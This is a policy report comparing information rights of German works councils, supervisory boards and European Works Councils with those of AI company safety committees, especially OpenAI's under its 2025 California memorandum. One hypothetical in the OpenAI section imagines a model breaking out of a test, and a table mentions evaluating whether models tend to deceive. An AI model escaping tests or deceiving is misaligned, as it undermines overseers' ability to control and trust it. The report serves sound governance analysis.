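# Making information rights work for AI safety committees: lessons from works councils and codetermined boards

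## Works councils, supervisory boards and AI safety committees

An information right requires a company's management to share specified information with another body inside the company, and gives that body a way to enforce the requirement. Lawmakers create such rights because the people who oversee management from inside the company get most of their information from management. Executives commission the figures, write the papers and decide when to send them. A works council with extensive powers may never get to use them if the papers arrive a week after the decision.

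AI companies have recently begun to set up safety committees, usually committees of the board of directors, to oversee the safety of their models. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has had one since 2024. Committee members need to know what a new model can do and what management plans to do with it while they can still change the plan. European labour law has dealt with a similar problem for about a century, above all in Germany, where employees have a legal share in company decisions. Under this system, called codetermination, the employees of a workplace elect a works council, and employees also hold seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the company's top managers.

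### The German bodies and their European relative

Germany passed its first national law on works councils in 1920. According to the Economic Policy Institute's research review *Codetermination and power in the workplace*, 100,000 workers protested against it outside the Reichstag, and labour activists thought it gave their representatives far too little power. The law in force today is the *Works Constitution Act* (2001), available in English from the Federal Ministry of Justice. It provides for a works council in every workplace with at least five permanent employees who are eligible to vote. Everyone aged 16 or over, except executives, can vote in the secret ballot held every four years. The council has one member in a workplace of 20 and 35 members in a workplace of 8,000.

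Staff do not have to elect a works council, but three employees or a trade union can start an election. *Works Constitution in Germany*, a guide for employers by the law firm Hogan Lovells, notes that councils are common in car making and chemicals but remarkably rare in information technology. Councils are legally separate from the unions, even if most of their members belong to one. Waas, in *Employee Representation at the Enterprise in Germany*, treats this independence as one of two basic features of the system. The other is a duty of employer and council to cooperate in good faith, which includes an absolute ban on strikes by the council. If talks fail, the council can go to conciliation or to court.

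A works council has its strongest say over daily working matters such as shifts, overtime, holiday rules and equipment that could monitor staff. It relies on the economic committee, which the English text of the Act calls the "finance committee", for information about the business itself. Every company with more than 100 permanent employees must have one. The works council appoints its three to seven members, who must all be employees and include at least one works councillor. The committee meets once a month, and the employer or a deputy must attend. Management must explain the company's finances, investment plans, new working methods, and planned closures and takeovers, and supply the relevant documents, unless doing so would endanger trade secrets. The committee discusses these matters with management and reports back to the works council, but it has no power to make decisions.

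The supervisory board belongs to company law. A large German company has two boards: a management board, which runs the business, and a supervisory board, which appoints the managers for up to five years at a time, oversees them and can dismiss them for serious cause. Nobody may sit on both. How many of the supervisors come from the employee side depends on the size of the workforce:

| Employees | Employee share of the supervisory board |
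|---|---|
| More than 500 | One third |
| More than 2,000 | Half: 6 of 12 seats |
| More than 10,000 | Half: 8 of 16 seats |
| More than 20,000 | Half: 10 of 20 seats |

The *Act on One-Third Participation of Employees in the Supervisory Board* (2004, Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection version) gives employees one third of the seats on the supervisory board. For larger companies, the *Act on the Co-determination of Employees* (1976, published on the government portal Gesetze im Internet) gives them half. Under the 1976 act, the employee representatives on a board of twelve are four people from the company, including one executive, and two union representatives.

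Employee representatives hold half the seats, but the shareholder side wins any vote on which it stays united. Electing the board's chair takes a two-thirds majority. If no candidate gets one, the shareholders' members choose the chair and the employees' members choose the deputy. If a vote is tied, the board votes again, and the chair has a casting vote if the second vote is also tied. Unions had wanted the full parity that already existed in coal and steel, but according to EPI, the business-friendly Free Democrats demanded the tie-breaker in return for their support in 1976.

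On the supervisory board, access to information is more equal than voting power. Every member may see the reports that management owes the board, and any single member may demand a further report, although management then delivers it to the whole board. An employee representative who can expect to lose every contested vote is still entitled to the same reports as the chair.

Fourteen of 30 European states have employee representation on boards in both the private and the public sector, most often with a third of the seats, according to worker-participation.eu, a website of the European Trade Union Institute. In the Netherlands, unusually, works councils nominate these board members, but the nominees cannot be employees of the company or of a union that bargains with it. They therefore resemble independent directors more than shop-floor delegates, which makes them more like the members of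 an AI safety committee.

A European Works Council (EWC) brings together employee representatives from the countries where a multinational operates. The rules cover companies with at least 1,000 employees in the European Economic Area and at least 150 in each of two member states, according to worker-participation.eu's *What is a European Works Council?*. Central management informs and consults the EWC on cross-border matters, but the EWC cannot block anything. *Directive (EU) 2025/2450* tightens these rules. Member states must put it into national law by 1 January 2028, and companies must follow it from 2 January 2029, according to AK Europa, the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour.

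### From information to approval

These bodies have different levels of rights. Suppose a manufacturer with 3,000 employees in Germany and 500 in Romania wants to close a German plant of 400 people and move the work to its Romanian site. The plant has a works council of nine members, and the company has an economic committee, a European Works Council (EWC) and a supervisory board of twelve.

The lowest rung is information, which the 2025 directive defines as the transmission of data that lets representatives acquaint themselves with a matter and examine it. A reporting duty requires management to inform representatives without being asked, while a right to ask requires it to answer or hand over documents only on request. The Works Constitution Act contains both, since the employer must inform the council comprehensively and in good time, and must open its files when the council asks. In the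 example, management must tell the economic committee and the works council about the closure while it is still a plan. According to Hogan Lovells, a plan exists once management has settled the broad measures, even if the supervisory board has not yet approved them. If the council had no further rights, it could warn the staff and call a lawyer, but management would not owe it a reply.

Consultation also lets the body give an opinion, which management must consider but need not follow. The EWC's rights are at this level. Under the new directive, it can give its opinion before management decides, and if it does so within a reasonable time, management must respond in writing, with reasons, before deciding. A closure in one country counts as a cross-border matter if workers in another can expect to be affected, as the Romanian workforce would in this case.

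In Germany, an employer that wants to close a plant must try to reach an agreement with the works council on whether, when and how to do so. If they can't agree, the talks can go to a conciliation committee, which has a neutral chair and equal numbers from each side. The council cannot force an agreement, but an employer that doesn't try to reach one owes compensation to the workers it dismisses, and some labour courts will halt the closure until it has tried.

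The one part of a plant closure that the works council can force is a social plan, an agreement on severance pay and other compensation. If the two sides fail to agree, the conciliation committee sets the amount. Although the council cannot keep the plant open, it can make the closure expensive, which gives management a reason to listen at the earlier stages.

The strongest right is approval, which means a decision cannot lawfully take effect until the body agrees. Works councils hold this right over matters that seem minor compared with a closure. If management wants the plant to work overtime in its last months to build up stock, it needs the council's consent, even for employees who volunteer. If the council withholds consent, the conciliation committee can replace it with its own ruling, so the right is not quite a veto.

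The closure itself may need the supervisory board's approval. German company law requires the company's articles or the board to list types of transaction that need the board's consent. If plant closures are on the list, management has to win a vote. If all six employee members vote against and all six shareholder members vote in favour, the board ties twice, the chair then casts the deciding vote for closure, and the plant closes. If the board refuses, management can ask the shareholders' meeting to override the refusal, which takes three quarters of the votes.

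Stronger rights, such as the right to approve decisions, depend on the right to information. A supervisory board that approves a closure based on a two-page summary has exercised its approval right but overseen very little.

### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Its making starts with a training run, a computation that occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months and adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts text, code and images well. Further rounds of training then shape how it follows instructions and solves problems. Along the way engineers save intermediate versions, which they can already test. Companies organise the work differently, but knowledge about the model tends to arise in the same places:

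| Stage | What the company learns | Who usually has it first |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | Cost, progress, early test scores, unexpected behaviour | The research and engineering teams that run the training |
| Model evaluations | Whether the model has dangerous abilities, such as help with weapons or break-ins to computer systems, and whether it tends to deceive | Internal safety and security teams; outside evaluators for the part they may examine |
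| Internal deployment | How the model behaves in real work, including accidents and misuse by staff | The teams that use it, and those that monitor the use |
| Release | Remaining risks, planned safeguards, commercial reasons for the date | Senior executives and the product team |

Most large developers have also published a safety framework that sets out which model abilities require which safeguards. Under such a framework, an evaluation score above a set threshold may require stricter security or a delay. The people who run and interpret the evaluation, or who decide how hard to try to draw out the model's abilities, therefore have a good deal of influence over whether those requirements apply.

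The public sees only the last stage of a model's development. If a safety committee first hears of a model at that stage, the company has already paid for the training, and staff may have been working with the model for weeks. Few people take part in the earlier decisions to start, change, pause, resume or scale up a training run. A statute can name the one decision at the centre of a plant closure, but for a model somebody has to specify which of a long series of decisions the committee must hear about.

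Some of the information a safety committee needs also does not exist until the company produces it. A company already knows how many people work in its plant, but it has to run a test to find out whether its model can help a novice make a pathogen. According to Hogan Lovells, German law in principle requires an employer to give the works council only information it already has, not to collect new data. A safety committee with the same right could not require the company to run an evaluation.

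### How far the comparison goes

A safety committee most closely resembles a supervisory board. Both sit above management, and most of their members work part-time and depend on papers that other people prepare. A works council has weaker formal powers over the business but a better view of it, because its members work in the plant and notice if machines start to disappear. Similarly, EPI finds that when employees have board seats, employers learn how their operations really run and employees get financial and strategic information. Outside directors on a safety committee lack daily knowledge of operations unless staff bring it to them.

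Members of AI safety committees also have less protection than works councillors and employee members of supervisory boards. Works councillors are elected, and during their term the employer can dismiss them only for good cause and with the consent of the council or a court. Removing an employee member from a large company's supervisory board takes a three-quarters vote of the people, or the delegates, who elected that member. The board of an AI company normally picks the members of its safety committee and can replace them, so a member who asks too many questions risks not being reappointed. In the American one-board model, the chief executive often sits on that board.

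The rights also have different legal sources. No agreement between a German employer and its staff can override the Works Constitution Act, and a council denied information can sue at the employer's expense. General company law gives directors some right to inspect company records, but the specific duties towards a safety committee mostly rest on a charter, company policy or contract, which whoever adopted it can usually amend. This is probably the largest difference between the cases, and drafters can reduce it, for instance by giving an outside party a say over amendments.

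Management has motives to withhold information from both works councils and safety committees, though the motives differ. A works council bargains for employees and can use what it learns to ask for more money, whereas a safety committee guards a mission that everybody in the company shares. But what a safety committee learns could lead it to delay a release, which would lose the company revenue and perhaps its lead over a rival. German codetermination is also less adversarial than the word "bargaining" suggests. EPI describes most existing arrangements as amicable places to exchange information, where employee members of boards often defer to the shareholder side and rarely shift major decisions. Its statistical evidence concerns wages, job security and productivity, so it shows only indirectly whether representatives got their papers in time.

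A social plan can compensate workers for a closure because those who lose from it are known and their losses can be valued in money. But the harm from a dangerous model would fall largely on people outside the company, and a conciliation committee could not settle it afterwards with severance pay.

Negotiating with a works council can also take much longer than an AI release decision, which companies in a race may make within days. Hogan Lovells describes a company that wanted to move its Hamburg office to Frankfurt. The works council, which had been in office for three months, refused to negotiate until its members had training and a financial adviser. The employer refused, declared that the talks had failed and asked the labour court for a conciliation board. Months later the court sided with the council, and by then the move had been delayed by almost a year.

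But German law has fast procedures too. A works council has one week to object to an ordinary dismissal and three days if the dismissal is without notice. In a company with more than 20 employees, the council's silence for a week after notice of a planned hire or transfer counts as consent. In urgent cases the employer may act first, but if the council disputes the urgency, the employer must apply to the labour court within three days or undo the step. A transfer can be undone because the employee can return to the old job. A company can similarly take a model off its own servers, but it cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded or stolen.

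## How often information comes late, incomplete or not at all

### Why managers withhold information

A manager who shares information with a works council also gives it something to bargain with. In *An Economic Analysis of Works Councils*, Freeman and Lazear (1995) argue that a council can make a company more productive and still leave its owners worse off, because employees may take a larger share of the result. Left to themselves, employers will therefore give a council too little power or not set one up at all, while employees would give it too much.

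In one model of information, management asks a plant's employees to work faster. In a good year, the faster pace only adds to profits, but in a bad year the plant will close without it. Employees dislike the faster pace but would accept it to keep their jobs. Only management knows which kind of year it is. Since management would like the faster pace every year, employees have no reason to believe management when it says the plant is in trouble.

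Suppose a company has ten such plants. The employees of each plant value a year at the normal pace at €10 million, a year at the fast pace at €6 million, and losing their jobs at zero. In a good year, the company earns €6 million from a plant at the normal pace and €10 million from one at the fast pace. In a bad year, it earns €2 million from a plant at the fast pace and closes any plant working at the normal pace.

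If eight of the ten plants are having a good year, employees get €80 million in total by refusing the faster pace everywhere and €60 million by accepting it everywhere. So they refuse, and the two plants in trouble close, although both sides wanted to keep them open. If a works council could read the accounts and tell employees which two plants were in trouble, the employees there would agree to work faster, and they would gain €12 million and the company €4 million.

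In general, employees refuse if the probability of a good year is above a threshold:

p* = (U_F − U_0) / (U_N − U_0)

U_N is the value to employees of the normal pace, U_F the value of the fast pace and U_0 the value of leaving the company. In the example, the threshold is 6/10, or 60%. It is lower if employees could find good jobs elsewhere, so they refuse more readily.

If only five of the ten plants are having a good year, employees do better by accepting the faster pace everywhere, and no plant closes. Information then helps them at the company's expense, because the five healthy plants go back to the normal pace:

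| Plants in a good year | Who gains or loses | Without information | With information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | Employees | €80 million | €92 million |
| 8 of 10 | Company | €48 million | €52 million |
| 5 of 10 | Employees | €60 million | €80 million |
| 5 of 10 | Company | €60 million | €40 million |

If a company voluntarily shows employees its accounts in every bad year, they will take its silence as a sign of a good year, and it can no longer pretend that a good year is bad. It will therefore volunteer the information only if it expects to gain more from saving troubled plants than it loses at healthy ones, and it has no reason to count what employees gain. Freeman and Lazear conclude that companies disclose less often than would be best for both sides together, and they argue for a legal duty to disclose on that basis.

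The argument has limits, some of which they point out. A company in real trouble will be tempted to show its accounts, so the bluff works only if the company can commit to silence, for instance by keeping its accounting and personnel departments apart. Disclosure also costs money, because someone has to audit the books and train employees to read them. Competitors may learn what the council learns, which gives managers a reason, and sometimes a pretext, for secrecy. The right to information helps only if the council can check the figures, since employees already distrust management's word.

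Freeman and the researcher Joel Rogers interviewed managers of multinationals in the winter of 1991–92, and the managers' answers fit the model. Several praised works councils as a way to pass on bad news, and one called them "more credible than management", but none praised them for telling employees about good years.

Management at an AI company would rather withhold a different kind of news, above all worrying evaluation results. A safety committee will probably hear quickly that a rival is catching up or that a model passed its tests.

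American companies tried voluntary works councils in the 1920s. At their peak, these covered about 10% of the workforce in manufacturing, mining, transport and public utilities. Companies consulted the councils but did not let them see the financial records. When business worsened, many companies took back these limited powers and cut wages and jobs without consulting them, and most had abandoned their councils within about a decade. A safety committee that depends on the company's own charter has the same weakness, since management will most want to get rid of it when money is short or a rival is ahead.

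### What works councils report

German law requires employers to inform works councils, but around 2000 most councils had to ask for information. The WSI, a research institute of the union-linked Hans Böckler Foundation, surveyed works councils in a representative sample of workplaces with at least 20 employees. According to Eurofound's *Survey examines industrial relations at establishment level in 1999/2000* (2001), 25% of the councils usually received information without asking and 30% received it after a first request. Another 24% regularly had to ask, and 18% had to invoke their legal rights.

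In practice, then, the reporting duty gave almost three quarters of the councils only a right to ask for information. Such a right would help a safety committee less than a works council, because outside directors cannot ask for the result of an evaluation they do not know about.

Some 64% of councils said that their employer sometimes tried to hinder their rights, and 13% said it often did. The share answering "often" was 19% in workplaces with 20 to 50 employees and 5% in those with more than 1,000. Only 24% of councils took conflicts to the labour court and 16% to an arbitration committee, so most seem to have settled their conflicts or put up with them.

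These figures are more than 25 years old. The WSI has kept surveying works councils, and Böckler Impuls (2024), the foundation's newsletter, reports that councils and managements mostly get on well. It also reports that employers obstruct more than one in five attempts to found a first council. The finding about good relations does not replace the old percentages, because a council can get on well with management and still have to ask for every document.

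A 2013 European survey gives a more favourable picture, with most employee representatives satisfied with the information they received. *What Do Workers Want?* (Addison and Teixeira, 2018) analyses answers from one representative in each of 6,249 workplaces across 28 countries. The questions covered information on the workplace's finances, jobs, new products, new processes and strategic plans. About four fifths of the representatives thought management made a sincere effort to involve them. Of these, 87% considered the information satisfactory, and 9% said management had told them nothing about a recent major personnel decision. Among those who saw no such effort, 47% were satisfied and 31% said they had been told nothing about such a decision.

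Even so, over 70% wanted more involvement in decisions. Representatives who found their information satisfactory were 27 percentage points less likely to want this, or 21 points less likely in workplaces that had recently been through a major personnel decision. Addison and Teixeira do not call this a causal effect. The same person answered all the questions, and a representative who distrusts management may give low ratings to everything it does, including the information it provides.

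European Works Councils (EWCs) do worse on timing. Jagodziński (2016), in *European Works Councils*, cites a survey of EWC members in which 24% of councils received information before management finalised a decision and 37% before it made the decision public. The share that learned of decisions only after the public did, or never, is 63% if the 37% includes the 24%, and 39% if it does not. The survey also found that 13% received no information and 30% were not consulted. This is partly because seven in ten EWCs met only once a year, and few companies will delay a restructuring plan until an annual meeting.

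In 2018, the European Trade Union Institute (ETUI), the research institute of the European unions, ran the largest survey of European Works Council (EWC) members so far. *Can anybody hear us?* (De Spiegelaere and Jagodziński, 2019) presents the answers of more than 1,600 representatives from over 300 EWCs. Only about one in five thought management generally informed or consulted them before the final decision (De Spiegelaere and Jagodziński, 2020, *Is there more than coffee for European Works Councils?*). About half thought management consulted them on cross-border matters. More than a third had received no training for the role in the previous three years.

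Compared with a survey about ten years earlier, EWCs met more often and their members were happier with the information they received. But the share who heard of decisions in time was no higher than the earlier 24%, as far as one can compare the two questions. De Spiegelaere and Jagodziński (2020) sum up the result in their slides on the survey, *EBR und SEBR Umfrage 2018*, as yes to information and no to consultation.

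The EU created EWCs after a case that resembles Freeman and Lazear's model. In January 1993 the management of Hoover's factory in Scotland told the unions that the plant would close, with the loss of almost 1,000 jobs, unless they accepted a pay freeze, a longer working week and worse terms for new recruits. The unions signed, and Hoover closed its French factory, which employed about 700 people. The two workforces had no common body where they could compare what management had told each of them. The outrage helped break a long deadlock over the first EWC directive, which was adopted in 1994. De Spiegelaere and Jagodziński think the same thing could most probably still happen, although the representatives would now at least know how to contact each other.

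Some EWCs are informed on time, and this seems to depend partly on management. *When are European Works Councils informed and consulted*, a statistical analysis of large-scale survey data, links an EWC's success to the structure and policy of management, the organisation of the employee side and the contact between the two. Several of the main factors depend directly or indirectly on managers' choices. The same legal right can therefore produce different results in two companies, which makes it hard to judge a right from its text.

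### What employee members of boards report

A seat on the board brings a person closer to the decision, but often not close enough to affect it. Between 2009 and 2012, Waddington and Conchon (2014), in *The UK policy challenges implicit in board-level employee representation*, surveyed employee board members in 17 European countries. About a quarter of those who received the questionnaire returned it, which gave 4,124 replies. The members chose the description that best matched what they did on the board:

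| Role on the board | All | Germany and Austria | Nordic countries | France and Luxembourg | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help to manage the company by taking part in decisions | 13% | 12% | 15% | 1% | 38% |
| Discuss until the board reaches a shared position | 20% | 16% | 24% | 8% | 35% |
| Control management through supervision | 22% | 32% | 11% | 11% | 16% |
| Give an opinion, but others decide | 29% | 29% | 30% | 61% | 8% |
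| Receive information, with little chance to discuss it | 16% | 12% | 21% | 20% | 3% |

Altogether, 45% of respondents said they were only informed or consulted, even though they were full board members. The Dutch members, who come from outside the company, reported the most influence. That would be encouraging for safety committees made up of outside directors, but only 37 Dutch members answered, and they may differ from the others in other ways.

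Waddington and Conchon also asked about restructuring. Of the 3,008 members whose company had restructured in the past two years, 32% said they were influential or very influential in the process, and 41% said they had little or no influence. Members in Central and Eastern Europe reported particularly little influence. Many of them sat on the board of a subsidiary whose foreign parent made the decisions, so their seat did not put them in contact with the decision-makers. The same could happen at an AI company that placed its safety committee in one legal entity and made its training decisions in another.

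These answers concern influence and do not directly show when the papers arrived. EPI also quotes interviews with Finnish representatives that are more relevant to timing. One said that management had already chosen its course by the time the matter came up, leaving only details to negotiate. Another said that the board worked through a fixed agenda by stating facts, with little discussion. Both had access to the board's information, but management had made the real decision elsewhere.

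*Personalrisiken im Hinblick auf (digitale) Transformationsprozesse* (Berger, Reinhardt and Büchel, 2023) looked at how well employee members of German supervisory boards follow digitalisation, a technical subject that changes quickly. It draws on two surveys, with 329 replies in the first half of 2021 and 357 in the following winter. Most respondents sat on boards under the 1976 act. In companies strongly affected by digital change, about half of the members said they lacked sufficient information about it. In the second survey, about 40% of all members said the same.

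Their managements did report on other risks. In the first survey, 73% of members said they always received information on the company's overall risks. German law has required an early-warning system for these risks, and reports on them to the supervisory board, since 1998. Only 32% said their board regularly discussed personnel risks, such as skill shortages or the loss of key employees. Managements seem to report better on subjects that regularly appear in the board papers than on new ones. A safety committee therefore probably needs a standing report on evaluations and internal deployment, even if its charter entitles it to information on "all material risks".

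Even when information arrived, only about a quarter of members had no difficulty interpreting it. The others mainly blamed time pressure, a lack of specialist knowledge and overloaded papers. Management could deliberately cause many of these problems by sending the board 400 pages two days before a meeting.

The German figures should be read with caution because only about 14% of the people contacted replied to each of the two surveys. Satisfaction with information about personnel risks also rose from 37% to 60% between the surveys, which were less than a year apart. Berger and colleagues suspect that the order and context of the questions changed the answers, though a different sample or training courses in between may have contributed. If questionnaire design can shift a result by anything like 23 points, small differences between surveys in this field are weak evidence of real differences.

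### What employers report, and what each side can know

Employers describe a much better relationship. HR Policy Global, an employers' association, surveyed companies with EWCs while the EU was debating stricter rules, and received 96 responses. About 70% called their EWC constructive or very constructive, 94% said it had become more effective over time, and only 5% had felt they needed a court ruling on the legal definitions. The association published the results to support its case against the new directive. In a statement to the German parliament for the employer-funded German Economic Institute, Stettes likewise describes managements and works councils as very satisfied with their cooperation, and warns that stronger council rights could damage it.

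Directors and executives often approve of codetermination too. In a Swedish study from 2000 that EPI cites, 61% of directors thought employee board members were good for the company overall, and 9% thought they were bad for it. In Germany, 71% of executives opposed abolishing board-level codetermination. EPI suggests that managers may like the arrangement because it gives them information and takes away little of their formal influence. If so, their approval is weak evidence that employee representatives can do much with what they learn.

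Freeman and Lazear concluded from the interviews of 1991–92 that large European companies obeyed the spirit as well as the letter of the information laws. This is hard to reconcile with the 18% of German councils that had to invoke the law a few years later. But both accounts may be accurate for the companies they describe, because the interviews covered multinationals and the WSI also found larger employers more open than small ones.

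The employers' and employees' surveys also measure different things. An EWC meeting can be constructive and leave both sides satisfied even if it takes place after the decision. The two sides disagree less about timing. Jagodziński mentions a survey of managers who confirmed that EWCs often receive information late, and who did not seem troubled by it. Managers are unlikely to invent such an admission, so it probably deserves more weight than either side's satisfaction score.

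Surveys of representatives may understate how much management withholds, because representatives cannot report the absence of a plan they never heard of. Even when management tells them about a plan, they often cannot tell when it made the decision or what it left out. Surveys may also overstate the problem, because representatives who want stronger rights have a reason to complain, and some will mistake a firm proposal for a final decision.

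Managers know when they made a decision, but they can choose a late date for it, such as the day of the formal vote. A company may spend six months preparing a closure before that vote. A manager who informs the European Works Council (EWC) the day before the vote can truthfully answer that the council was informed before the decision.

Dated documents would be better evidence of delays than questionnaires, which rely on memory, and much harder to dispute. A company could record when an evaluation result first reached an executive and when the safety committee received it, so that the committee could measure the delay. The log would still miss results that nobody entered.

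### What codetermination changes

Economists find that codetermination changes little in how companies perform, which is roughly what one would expect if representatives mostly hear late and rarely win votes. In their review for EPI, Jäger, Noy and Schoefer report that giving workers a minority of board seats does not affect wages and may slightly improve job security. The effects on productivity, profitability and capital per worker are zero or small and positive. Stronger rights in the workplace may raise wages a little and make jobs more secure, possibly at the expense of people who do not yet work there. Company performance does not seem to suffer.

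Finland is a good test of giving employees information but little power. In 1991 it gave employees in companies with at least 150 staff a right to representation on boards or advisory councils, mainly to improve communication between staff and management. *Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2025) compares the change in companies covered by the reform with the change over the same period in companies it did not cover (a difference-in-differences design). The reform raised labour productivity. It had no effect on how many employees quit and at most small positive effects on other measures of job quality, but companies laid off fewer people during the recession of those years.

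Freeman and Lazear's model would predict the fall in layoffs if employees became more willing to make concessions in a real crisis. The study does not show that this was the reason, since managers may also have learned from employees how to save money without cutting jobs. In an earlier version of the study, Harju, Jäger and Schoefer concluded from interviews and surveys that the representatives helped to share information but did not increase labour's power. A law that introduced shop-floor representation in 2008 had similarly limited effects.

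Jäger, Noy and Schoefer think the effects are small probably because the rights are weak. Shareholders can outvote employees almost everywhere, and in most countries management can listen to workplace representatives and then ignore them. This explanation is plausible but hard to confirm, because there is little reliable evidence on the strongest arrangements. The researchers point to gaps in the evidence on powerful German works councils and on the boards of German coal and steel companies, where employees have full parity.

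Weak rights, too, are probably only part of the explanation. Swedish employee members hardly take part in board discussions of strategy, and fewer than 5% of Finnish representatives report any influence on strategic decisions. An Austrian member quoted by EPI saw running the company as management's job and did not want to interfere. More votes or earlier papers would make little difference to a member who sees the role this way. Companies that appoint their own safety committees can choose people who share that view.

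The outcome studies also provide little evidence about rare decisions. They measure averages across many companies and years, but a safety committee might be worth having even if it stopped only one dangerous release in a decade. The company's productivity figures would look much the same if the committee had never stopped anything.

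## What AI safety committees may know, and the test at OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI reorganised itself in October 2025. The original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of a new for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC, which builds and sells the models. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a company whose directors pursue a stated public purpose alongside profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware oversee charities and could have challenged the reorganisation, so OpenAI made commitments to both. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out these commitments, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarises them. The two documents are among the most detailed public texts on what an AI safety committee may do and know.

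### What the California memorandum grants

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation's board. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board. The memorandum divides the relevant rights among the committee, its chair and the foundation:

| Paragraph | Right | Holder |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Oversight of safety and security in developing and deploying models, with an "effective approval right" over the company's actions in this area | The committee, through a contract between the foundation and the company |
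| 10 | Attendance at all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and the information that board receives | The committee's chair |
| 11 | Power to require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if the company's risk thresholds would allow it | The committee |
| 13 | Free use of the company's staff, research, models and other resources, as far as the foundation reasonably needs them | The foundation |

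On paper, the committee has more power over a release than a works council has over a plant closure. The memorandum provides no conciliation committee, casting vote or shareholders' meeting to overrule it. In safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity.

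The right to information is much weaker. Under paragraph 10, the chair receives whatever the company regularly shares with its board, plus anything else it shares with the board about safety and security. So the chair is entitled only to what management has decided to tell the directors. Suppose a research team sees a model break out of a test in May, its managers discuss it in June, and nobody tells the company's board until September. OpenAI could wait until then to tell the chair without breaching paragraph 10, and if nobody ever told the board, paragraph 10 would not require OpenAI to tell the chair at all.

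Paragraph 10 does solve a smaller problem, which is that the committee sits in one legal entity while the company makes its training decisions in another. The same arrangement left many employee board members in Central and Eastern Europe with little influence. Paragraph 10 lets the chair attend the company's board meetings, so the company's directors cannot easily keep things from the chair. But the directors may get their papers late too, and only the chair has the right to attend. The other committee members depend on what the chair passes on, whereas any member of a German supervisory board can demand a further report.

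Paragraph 13 could serve as a right to ask for information, since it lets the foundation call on the company's employees and advanced research. A committee with such access could send somebody to read the evaluation logs. If the foundation and the company disagree about what the foundation needs, the foundation's board decides. But nine of that board's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment by critics a year after the reorganisation. The committee would therefore depend mostly on the company's own directors to settle a dispute over access.

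OpenAI's policies give the committee somewhat more. When the company announced in September 2024 that Kolter would chair the committee, it said its leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases and send it regular reports on current and future models. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, lets the committee require reports and information from the company's leadership. So leaders seem to have a duty to report to the committee before major releases, and the committee seems to have a right to ask for information at other times. Both the duty and the right rest on company policy, which OpenAI can rewrite.

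The attorney general drafted a stronger information right for the state. Before the foundation consents to a change of control or certain other changes to the company's structure, it must give the attorney general 21 days' written notice with all material facts. An incomplete notice does not count as filed. The attorney general can also demand more information and must receive it promptly. The memorandum contains no such rule for the committee.

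Only OpenAI and the attorney general are parties to the memorandum, so a committee that doesn't get its papers probably cannot sue under it. It could complain to the attorney general, whose office can meet the company's senior managers every quarter. The foundation must also give the attorney general advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority. The memorandum can end only if both parties agree, so the power to halt releases is probably more secure than rights that appear only in company policy.

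Several documents that define these rights are not public. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a coalition of critics, notes that the committee's powers rest partly on an unpublished board resolution from September 2024. The contract that creates the approval right is also unpublished. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which actions count as "relating to safety and security". The phrase might cover only major releases, or also the start of a training run or the restart of a test after an accident.

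### Other companies and the European Code

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, relies on its board and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic said in September 2023 that the trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect a growing share of the board, eventually a majority. The trust's special class of stock also entitles it to notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company. The trust's main power is electing directors. A trustee who objects to a training decision cannot stop it but can help choose different directors, which may take months.

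The trust received information on model evaluations by another route. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer decided whether a model's abilities called for stronger safeguards. If they chose to proceed, they first had to share their decision with the board and the trust, along with the report on the model's abilities and the feedback on it.

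This was a better information right than paragraph 10 of the California memorandum, because it named the documents and required management to send them before acting. But it set no minimum notice period, so an email sent an hour before would have complied. Management also did not need the trust's approval for the decision. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since 2024, so the trustees' current rights may differ.

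Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, uses internal councils. Under the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model whose test results come close to a dangerous level of ability triggers a response plan, which "appropriate" governance bodies must review and approve. The framework lists three councils as examples but does not specify which of them must approve a plan. Senior managers lead the laboratory's own councils. In 2025, co-founder Shane Legg led the AGI Safety Council, and chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council.

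Because their members run the work, such councils probably hear bad news sooner than outside directors would, but they cannot provide independent oversight. Google has published little about what the councils report to the directors of its parent company, Alphabet, or whether they have ever delayed a model.

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) comes closest to a common standard. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have done so. Its safety and security chapter requires developers of the most capable models to assign responsibility for large-scale risks at every level of the organisation. Somebody must oversee risk management, and the Code suggests giving this job to a board committee or an independent council. Other people must manage the risks, monitor them, and check that the safeguards work.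 The company must give all of them suitable staff, money, computing power and access to information.

The Code's governance rules thus require a developer to have an overseer and keep it informed, but they do not specify which documents it must receive or by when. A company could probably comply by sending its board committee a quarterly summary. The surveys of European Works Councils suggest that information provided under a general entitlement like this will often be accurate but late.

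### What OpenAI's earlier board did not hear

In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. According to The Verge, the board said he had failed to be "consistently candid in his communications". Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

One of them, Helen Toner, gave examples in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had not told it he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. She also said he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so it could hardly judge how well they worked. OpenAI's new chair, Bret Taylor, responded that an outside law firm had found that concerns about product safety or security did not lead to Altman's dismissal. Toner's complaint, however, was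 about what the directors could know, not why they dismissed him.

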